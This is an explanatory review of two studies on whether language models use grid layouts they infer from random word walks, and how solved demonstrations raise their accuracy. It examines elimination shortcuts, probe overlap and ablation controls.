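In the second experiment, the prompt contained a walk followed by examples of a rule. With the grid above, the rule "move two steps down" might look like this:

```
apple → box
milk → math
car → sun
bird →
```

The answer is "sand", which never comes directly after "bird" in the walk, so the model cannot find it by copying a transition. It has to combine steps or use the positions of the words. A one-step version of the rule maps "bird" to "milk", a transition that does appear in the walk. Prompts usually contained ten examples, but only six for the two-step rule on the small grid, where only eight exist.

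All the open models struggled, and their best accuracy was about 40%, for both rules on the 4-by-4 grid. Lepori and colleagues calculate that for the one-step rule, randomly picking a word that had appeared next to the query would be right 33.3% of the time. For the two-step rule, randomly picking an unused word would also be right a third of the time, because the rule's eight examples use each of the 16 words exactly once, and six examples and the query leave three words unused. Accuracy of 40% therefore does not show that the models used the layout at all.

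A model could fail this task because it can't work out the rule from the examples, or because it can't apply the rule to a layout it knows only from a walk. Lepori and colleagues used two checks to separate these possibilities.

The first replaced the walk with an explicit description of the grid, listing each word with its coordinates, and kept the same kind of examples. Accuracy rose substantially in most cases, which would not have happened if the rule were the obstacle. Some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid with both rules, so they could learn the rule from examples once they had the layout in a usable form.

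The second check measured whether the layout was still present in the rule examples, where the model had to use it. The researchers compared the energy of the words' hidden states in the walk with that of the same words in the examples, dividing both by the total distance between words. The energy was higher in the examples, so the hidden states there reflected the grid less faithfully. A model comparing "apple" with "box" to infer "two steps down" would therefore have less information about their positions than it had in the walk.

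Lepori and colleagues conclude that the structure is largely "inert", meaning that the model encodes it but can't use it for a new task. Their checks support a slightly different description, in which the model encodes the layout while it reads the walk, but much of that information is missing from its representations of the words when they appear again. Neighbour mixing would explain this, because each word in the walk follows one of its neighbours, while "box" in "apple → box" follows an arrow. If the encoded layout depends on mixing each word with the preceding one, it should fade as soon as the walk ends.

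The first check put coordinates in the prompt, which gave the model numbers it could look up and compare. That may be easier than using a map in its hidden states, even an accurate one. The check therefore shows that learning the rule is not the main obstacle for the better models, but it does not show how well they would do with a perfect internal map. The researchers also did not change the map to see whether the answers changed, so the models may have used it a little.

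### Reasoning models

Models that reason in writing might avoid the problem, because they can work out the layout step by step in words. Lepori and colleagues gave the same rules to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, with walks of 1,500 words on the grids and 1,500 neighbouring pairs on the lines. These models did better than the open ones, especially on lines, where some made real progress with the one-step and two-step rules, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. All four models date from 2025, so the results do not show what current models can do.

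Both Gemini models solved the problems almost perfectly when they were told the layout, so the rule was not the difficulty. Their hidden states are not public, so the researchers asked the models to describe the structure behind a walk. The models usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but the test was lenient, because an answer counted as correct even if it put every word in the wrong place. Telling the models the grid's size and that the rule maps one position to another improved their accuracy on the rules but did not make it perfect.

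Written reasoning did not help consistently. Limiting it to 128 tokens generally lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but switching it off sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably better. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its hidden states, and that these were more accurate than its written attempts to reconstruct the layout.

The researchers also tested whether the open models had failed to connect the examples to the walk. They put three rounds of the task before the query, each with a 500-word walk and three examples of the rule, and kept every word in the same place across rounds. Accuracy on the 5-by-5 grid remained poor, although *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* later reported better performance with additional demonstrations of a different kind.

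## How demonstrations help a model use a structure it has already represented

The models that Lepori and colleagues tested could represent the layout of a grid of words after reading a walk through it, but mostly failed to apply a rule such as "move two steps" to that layout. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) showed models similar problems with their solutions before giving them this task. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested, while the layout was about as readable from the hidden states as without the demonstrations. They conclude that the demonstrations help models use the layout rather than represent it. The rise in accuracy is clear, but the evidence that it comes from using the layout is mixed.

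### Whole problems as demonstrations

Each problem begins with a walk of 48 to 80 words, all names of fruit. A reader can work out the grid behind the published example from its walk and rule examples. The question mark stands for a word that never appears in the walk.

```
prune   plum     tomato     ?
pear    berry    cucumber   banana
lemon   lime     cherry     fig
peach   citrus   apple      strawberry
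```

The model never sees this grid. After the walk, it sees six examples of a rule and then the query:

```
peach → apple
lime → fig
citrus → strawberry
berry → banana
prune → tomato
lemon → cherry
pear →
```

The rule is to move two steps to the right, so the answer is "cucumber". The researchers give examples instead of stating the rule because a walk does not reveal which direction is right. Turning the grid on its side would produce the same walks.

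A demonstration in this study is a complete problem of this kind, with its own walk, rule examples and solved query. It follows the same rule as the final problem, but with different words in different places. "Zero-shot" therefore means that the prompt contains no demonstrations. The prompt still includes the final problem's six examples of the rule, so it would count as few-shot in most other studies.

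Besides the 4-by-4 grid, the researchers used a 5-by-5 grid, a 3-by-5 grid, a triangular grid and a torus (a grid whose opposite edges are joined). To prevent simple copying, they left out line graphs, where a model could often answer with the word two places earlier in the walk, and dropped queries whose answer was exactly two places from the query word. For the open models, they took the highest-scoring graph word as the answer, so learning the answer format cannot explain the gains.

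### How accuracy changes

Matsutani and colleagues tested 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations on the same 300 queries per graph. Demonstrations raised accuracy on every graph in three Qwen3 models (4B, 8B and 14B), and the gains levelled off as the number of demonstrations grew. Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 4 12B and Ministral 3 8B gave similar results.

Accuracy also rose when all the demonstrations came from the other four graphs, so demonstrations can help without sharing the final problem's layout. What the model learns from them must therefore apply to several layouts. For instance, it may learn that the rule examples refer to the walk, or that an answer is usually a word that does not appear in the examples.

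Demonstrations also substantially helped three closed models: Qwen3.7-Plus, GPT-6.1-Terra and Gemini-3.8-Flash. The researchers told the models to answer with one word from a list and turned off their written reasoning, or set it to low for Gemini. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, whereas the reasoning models that Lepori and colleagues tested had collapsed on grids even with long written reasoning.

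Lepori's group had also tried showing three rounds of the task, without success. Matsutani and colleagues point out that every word kept the same place across rounds in that version, which might let a model copy or eliminate answers. But that would make the task easier, so it does not explain why the earlier attempt failed. The two studies also differed in the number of demonstrations, the models and the scoring.

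### Answering by elimination

A model can do fairly well on this task without using the layout. On the 4-by-4 grid, as in the earlier version of the task, the answer must be one of the three words that the examples and the query leave unused. Accuracy is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{answer is an unused word}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answer is an unused word})$$

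Guessing among all 16 words gives an expected accuracy of 3/16 × 1/3, or 6.25%. A model that always picks an unused word but otherwise guesses would score 1/3, or 33.3%. Ruling out used words could alone multiply accuracy by more than five.

Matsutani and colleagues measured how often seven models chose an unused word, and how often that choice was right, on the square and triangular 4-by-4 grids. The models chose unused words more often as demonstrations were added, so they were learning to eliminate used ones. When they chose an unused word, they were right more than a third of the time, and more often than without demonstrations. This accuracy improved modestly in Llama 3.2 3B and greatly in the closed models. The researchers conclude that elimination accounts for much, but not all, of the overall gain.

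However, one third is too low a threshold for ruling out elimination. The researchers used only queries whose answer occurs in the walk, and a short walk can miss some words. In the problem above, the unused words are "plum", "cucumber" and the word the walk never reaches. A model that guesses between "plum" and "cucumber" would be right half the time.

Finding the answer then requires some local relations between words but no map of the whole grid. The walk puts "pear" next to "lemon", and the examples map "lemon" to "cherry", so the answer should be next to "cherry". The walk shows four neighbours of "cherry", and the examples have used all of them except "cucumber".

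The torus also has a shortcut. It is four words wide, so moving two steps right twice leads back to the start, and any pair that follows the rule also follows it in reverse. If the six examples were drawn at random from the other 15 pairs, they would include the reverse of the query 40% of the time, and the model could copy the answer from it.

Shuffling the words in the final problem's walk is a better test, because it removes the information about neighbours but leaves the same words in the prompt. A model that relies only on elimination should do equally well on a shuffled walk. The Qwen3 models did only slightly worse, which suggests that elimination explains most of their success. The closed models did clearly worse, so they must have used the order of the walk.

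This is a problem for the study's account of what happens inside the models. The best behavioural evidence that demonstrations help a model use the layout comes from closed models, whose hidden states the researchers could not examine. Most of the internal measurements come from Qwen3 models, which could answer nearly as well without a layout.

The researchers also removed or corrupted parts of the demonstrations. Accuracy fell substantially when the demonstrations contained only rule examples. It fell further when the walks were intact but the rule examples had random answers, and most when the demonstrations contained only walks. The researchers infer that a demonstration needs both a walk and rule examples that match it. However, a model that learns to answer by elimination would also need both. Without a walk, a demonstration cannot show that the answer is one of the walk's words, and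 random answers often repeat words that the model should rule out.

*In-Context Algebra* (2025) provides independent evidence that transformers can eliminate candidates internally. It identified an "elimination subspace" of about 16 dimensions in the final attention layer of a model that solves algebra problems. A probe could use this subspace to identify which answers the earlier facts ruled out. After the researchers excluded problems that ended with a fact about the identity element, changing this part of the hidden state almost always changed the model's answer as predicted. Nobody has looked for a similar subspace in the grid task.

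### Puzzles, websites and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues gave Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models four other tests to see whether the benefit extends beyond graphs. As in the graph task, the demonstrations came from situations different from the query's. Scores rose with demonstrations on all four tests.

Two of the tests were ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, collections of puzzles in which the model infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Even zero-shot prompts contained the puzzle's own examples, and each demonstration was a different puzzle with its solution. Completely correct answers were rare, so the researchers scored the share of cells with the right colour, allowing two attempts. This score is hard to interpret because copying the input grid gets more than half the cells right on both tests. A model can therefore raise its score considerably without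 solving any more puzzles.

In the web test, a model received a page's code, a goal and the actions so far, and had to choose the next action. The test covered 1,373 steps from 177 tasks, and the demonstrations came from other websites. The demonstrations could help by showing how pages are structured, but also by showing how to pick an item from the list of options and name the action.

The Othello test gave the model a list of moves, without naming the game, and asked for a legal next move. Elimination is again a possible explanation, because a model could learn from the demonstrations that moves never repeat and more than double its score without representing the board. A square chosen at random from all 64 is a legal move 15.9% of the time, compared with 41.4% for one chosen at random from the empty squares.

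These tests show that solved problems from other situations can help in practice. The researchers did not examine the models' hidden states during the tests, so the results add no evidence about how demonstrations work.

### What stays the same

To measure how well the hidden states represent the layout, Matsutani and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over its occurrences in the final problem's walk. They then trained a linear probe to turn each average $h_u$ into a point $z_u$ with two coordinates, or four for the torus. The probe predicts that words $u$ and $v$ are neighbours with probability

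$$p_{uv} = \sigma\big(\beta - \lVert z_u - z_v\rVert^2\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\beta$ is a number the probe learns. If $\beta$ is 2, two words whose points are 1 apart get a probability of σ(1) = 0.73, and two words whose points are 2 apart get σ(−2) = 0.12.

The researchers scored the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen pair of neighbours a higher probability than a randomly chosen pair of non-neighbours. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The words change places from one problem to the next, so the probe cannot succeed by memorising which words are neighbours.

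In Qwen3 4B on the 4-by-4 grid, the score at layer 20 was 0.779 without demonstrations and 0.765 with 16. Demonstrations therefore did not make the layout easier to read in the walk, and may have made it slightly harder. The Dirichlet energy of the walk's words, which is low when neighbours have similar hidden states, also stayed about the same.

Adding demonstrations also changed the words' relative positions only slightly. The researchers measured the distances between all pairs of words, rescaled them to a common overall size, and compared them between prompts. For the same problem, the distances with demonstrations differed from the zero-shot distances by about the same small amount, however many demonstrations there were. The distances differed much more between problems that put different words in the same grid.

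A probe can identify a word's neighbours even if the model has no full map. The mixing of adjacent words that can produce a visible grid would also make neighbours readable, as expected under the induction-circuit account of the earlier task. A constant probe score therefore shows that demonstrations leave this information about as readable as before, but not whether the model has a map or only traces of which words appeared side by side.

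### What moves

Although the layout stayed readable, the directions from which the probe read it changed. A two-coordinate probe uses a plane within the model's 2,560-dimensional hidden states. To compare the planes from two probes, Matsutani and colleagues calculated their overlap:

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Pi\,\Pi')}{r}$$

$\Pi$ and $\Pi'$ are the matrices that project a vector onto each plane, $r$ is the number of dimensions of each plane, here 2, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical planes have an overlap of 1, and planes at right angles in every direction have an overlap of 0. A floor and a wall share the direction along which they meet, and their other directions are perpendicular, so their overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

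The table shows averages over five random seeds for Qwen3 4B on the 4-by-4 grid. The first three rows are AUROC scores.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 20 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot probe on zero-shot prompts | 0.702 | 0.779 | 0.761 |
| 16-demonstration probe on 16-demonstration prompts | 0.689 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| Zero-shot probe on 16-demonstration prompts | 0.647 | 0.711 | 0.656 |
| Overlap of planes, 0 and 16 demonstrations | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
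| Overlap of planes, 16 and 32 demonstrations | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

In the later layers, the plane changed a great deal between 0 and 16 demonstrations but little between 16 and 32. The researchers call this a relocation of the representation. It was far from complete, since the planes still overlapped much more than two random planes in this space would (about 2/2,560, or 0.0008). The zero-shot probe also still worked to some extent on prompts with demonstrations.

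Low overlap can exaggerate the change if many planes contain similar information, because the best plane for one kind of prompt may then be only slightly better than the best plane for the other. Such redundancy seems likely here, since the researchers could still recover much of the layout with a new probe after removing many of the directions that earlier probes used. The zero-shot probe's lower score on prompts with demonstrations is better evidence of a real change, and that drop was more moderate.

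The change is largest at layer 36, the last layer of Qwen3 4B. No attention follows this layer, so information in the walk's hidden states there cannot reach the final token and affect the answer. The smaller change at layer 20 is therefore more relevant to how the model uses the layout.

### The shot vector

The researchers also measured how far demonstrations shift the hidden states of the walk as a whole. They call the average difference the shot vector:

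$$\Delta = \text{mean of } \big(h_u^{\text{with demonstrations}} - h_u^{\text{zero-shot}}\big)$$

The mean is over all words and test problems. A task vector instead comes from the token just before the answer, and the shot vector was nearly at right angles to it.

The shot vector was also nearly at right angles to the plane that contains the layout, which the researchers describe as a shift away from that plane. However, almost any vector would look like this in so many dimensions. A random direction has, on average, 2/2,560 of its squared length in a given plane. The typical angle is

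$$\arccos\sqrt{2/2560} \approx 88.4^\circ$$

An angle close to 90 degrees therefore shows only that the shift is not aligned with the layout.

The shot vector also cannot explain why the probes changed, because the probe uses distances between words. Shifting every word equally does not change those distances, even if the shift lies within the plane. Either the words must have moved relative to one another in the full hidden states, or the probe must have been fitted to different directions with similar information. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that the shot vector captures only the displacement, and they also rely on the overlap and the probe scores.

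Any demonstrations would cause some shift, because the walk comes after them and its hidden states can contain information from them. Replacing the demonstrations with unrelated text of the same length would show how much of the shift is specific to solved problems.

Relocation and higher accuracy occur together, but the measurements do not show whether one causes the other, because demonstrations could produce both independently. One test would be to add the shot vector to the walk in a zero-shot prompt, or to rotate the zero-shot layout into the plane it occupies after demonstrations. If accuracy then rose, the relocation would be at least part of the cause. Researchers established the effect of task vectors similarly, by inserting them into prompts without examples.

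### From the walk to the rule examples

To use the layout, a model must connect it with the rule examples. Lepori and colleagues found that the layout was less visible in the model's representations of words in the rule examples than in its representations of the same words during the walk. Matsutani and colleagues found that demonstrations reduced this gap. As the number of demonstrations grew, the Dirichlet energy of the words in the rule examples fell, while that of the words in the walk stayed level. A probe trained on the walk also recovered the layout more accurately from the rule examples.

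This result fits the idea of improved use better than the relocation does, because it concerns information reaching the place where the model needs it. It also means that the representation stays the same only in the walk. However, the published measurements come from the final layer, where the hidden states of the rule examples can no longer influence the answer. The same change in the middle layers would be much stronger evidence.

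Attention from the final token changed too. The researchers calculated what share of it went to the final problem's walk, counting only attention to that walk and to the rule examples after it:

$$\text{walk share} = \frac{\text{attention to the walk}}{\text{attention to the walk} + \text{attention to the rule examples}}$$

The walk's share was higher with 16 demonstrations than with none, especially in the middle and late layers. Accounting for the size of the vectors that attention moves gave a similar result.

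The walk's share of attention can rise without any increase in attention to the walk. Suppose the final token's attention weight is 0.1 on the walk and 0.3 on the rule examples, so the walk's share of the combined weight is 25%. If demonstrations reduce the weight on the rule examples to 0.1, the walk's share rises to 50%, although its weight is still 0.1. Demonstrations could have this effect because they already show the general form of the rule. Elimination could also draw attention to the walk, since the model has to find a word there that the examples have not used.

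### Removing the layout

To test whether the model uses the layout, Matsutani and colleagues removed it from the walk and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell. With $\bar h$ for the average hidden state of the problem's words, they changed each word's hidden state to

$$h_u \leftarrow h_u - \Pi\,(h_u - \bar h)$$

This gives all the words the same position within the plane. They did this at every layer, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process up to 20 times. As a control, they made changes of the same size in random directions at right angles to the layout.

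The researchers give several reasons for this control. A prompt with demonstrations differs from a zero-shot prompt in length and in how likely the right answer is to begin with. The intervention may also be larger in one of them, and later layers may be better at repairing the damage. Comparing each removal with a random change of the same size is meant to cancel these differences. Their measure of increased use is

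$$D = (G_{16} - R_{16}) - (G_0 - R_0)$$

where $G$ is the loss from removing the graph's layout, $R$ is the loss from the random change, and the subscripts give the number of demonstrations. The table shows the losses in log-probability for Qwen3 4B on the 4-by-4 grid, and the averages over all five graphs for each model.

| | Layout removed, zero-shot | Layout removed, 16 demonstrations | Random change, zero-shot | Random change, 16 demonstrations | D |
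|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 4-by-4 grid | 0.117 | 0.106 | 0.221 | 0.052 | 0.158 |
| 4B, five graphs | 0.134 | 0.125 | 0.269 | 0.092 | 0.169 |
| 8B, five graphs | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.143 | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| 14B, five graphs | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.116 |

For the 4B model on the 4-by-4 grid, $D$ is (0.106 − 0.052) − (0.117 − 0.221) = 0.054 + 0.104 = 0.158. Removing the layout lowered the probability of the right answer by about 10% with demonstrations (a loss of 0.106) and about 11% without them (a loss of 0.117). $D$ is positive only because the control's effect fell from 0.221 without demonstrations to 0.052 with them.

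The same pattern appears across the 15 combinations of model and graph. $D$ was positive in all of them and statistically significant in 12. The loss from the random change fell every time, from an average of 0.176 to 0.062. The loss from removing the layout rose in 8 cases and fell in 7, and its average hardly changed, from 0.085 to 0.083.

The argument could still be right. If demonstrations make a model more tolerant of damage in general, the loss from removing the layout should shrink along with the loss from the control. In the 4B model on the 4-by-4 grid, the control's effect fell by about three quarters. A similar fall would have reduced the loss from removing the layout from 0.117 to about 0.028, but it fell only to 0.106. On this reading, the demonstrations made the model rely more on the layout, and greater tolerance of damage hid the increase.

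That reading assumes that the added tolerance protects equally against both kinds of change, which is doubtful. Words usually differ very little in a random plane, so the researchers had to magnify the random change to match the size of the other one. Suppose a word differs from the average by 1 in the layout's plane and by 0.1 in a random plane. Removing the layout turns the 1 into 0, which makes the word more typical. The control subtracts 1 from 0.1 and leaves −0.9, which makes the word less typical in a direction where words barely differ. Demonstrations could make a model better at ignoring such odd values without making it rely more on the layout.

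The 14B model provides the best evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Removing the layout did more harm with demonstrations than without them on all five graphs, and the average loss rose from 0.012 to 0.062. This rise accounts for over 40% of the model's average $D$, so the result doesn't depend only on the control. Even with demonstrations, the loss is only about 6% of the right answer's probability.

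### How good a test removal is

Researchers who remove information from a model usually check whether the targeted removal does more harm than a random one. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the BERT experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who removed information in repeated rounds, as the graph study does. Removing information about grammatical dependencies cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 8.7%, but removing the same number of random directions cut it to 4.7%. Random removal also did more harm for detailed parts of speech, though not for broad ones. In two of the three cases, the drop therefore doesn't show that BERT used the information. Two methods that were more precise, removing at most 45 directions instead of hundreds, did more harm than their random controls in all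 three cases.

By this standard, the graph study gives no evidence that the models used the layout without demonstrations, because the random change did more harm than removing the layout in 14 of the 15 combinations. With 16 demonstrations, removing the layout did more harm in 9 of the 15. Matsutani and colleagues predict a change in this direction, but in the other six combinations, removing the layout was still no worse than a random change.

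The removal was also incomplete. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that deleting a probe's directions can show whether a model needs some information only if a new probe, trained after the deletion, can't find that information. Suppose a hidden state stores the same value twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read the value perfectly. If later layers use the second copy, the model's answer won't change, even though the model needs the value.

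After 20 rounds of removal in the graph study, a new probe on layer 20 of Qwen3 4B still scored 0.70 without demonstrations and 0.68 with 16, down from 0.78 and 0.76. About 70% of the excess over guessing remained, so the small losses in the table may underestimate how much the models use the layout, both with and without demonstrations. Jiang found that a more thorough removal can reverse the conclusion. In two pretrained models, it lowered accuracy by a relative 71% and 89% on tasks that require tracking a changing state, while random removals of the same size lowered it by less than 3%.

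Even completely removing the layout's directions could reduce accuracy in a model that doesn't use the words' positions. The directions may also help the model tell the words apart, and elimination depends on knowing which words are in the walk. Matsutani and colleagues say their control accounts for removing directions in general, but not for removing other information relevant to the task. They also describe the increased use of the layout as partial, and as only one of several causes of the higher accuracy. Their definition of a world model covers only fixed structures, and they leave larger models and the effects of further training to later work.

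Changing the layout would be more informative than removing it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues moved a model's predictions towards a particular graph, and Xu and colleagues used the difference between two concepts to shift an answer from one to the other. In the fruit grid, one could edit the walk's hidden states to give "pear" the position of "peach" without changing anything else about "pear". A model that uses the layout should then favour "apple" over "cucumber", even though elimination would rule out "apple" because it is already in the rule examples. If the answer changed in this way only when the prompt contained solved problems, that would be direct evidence that demonstrations make the model use the layout.
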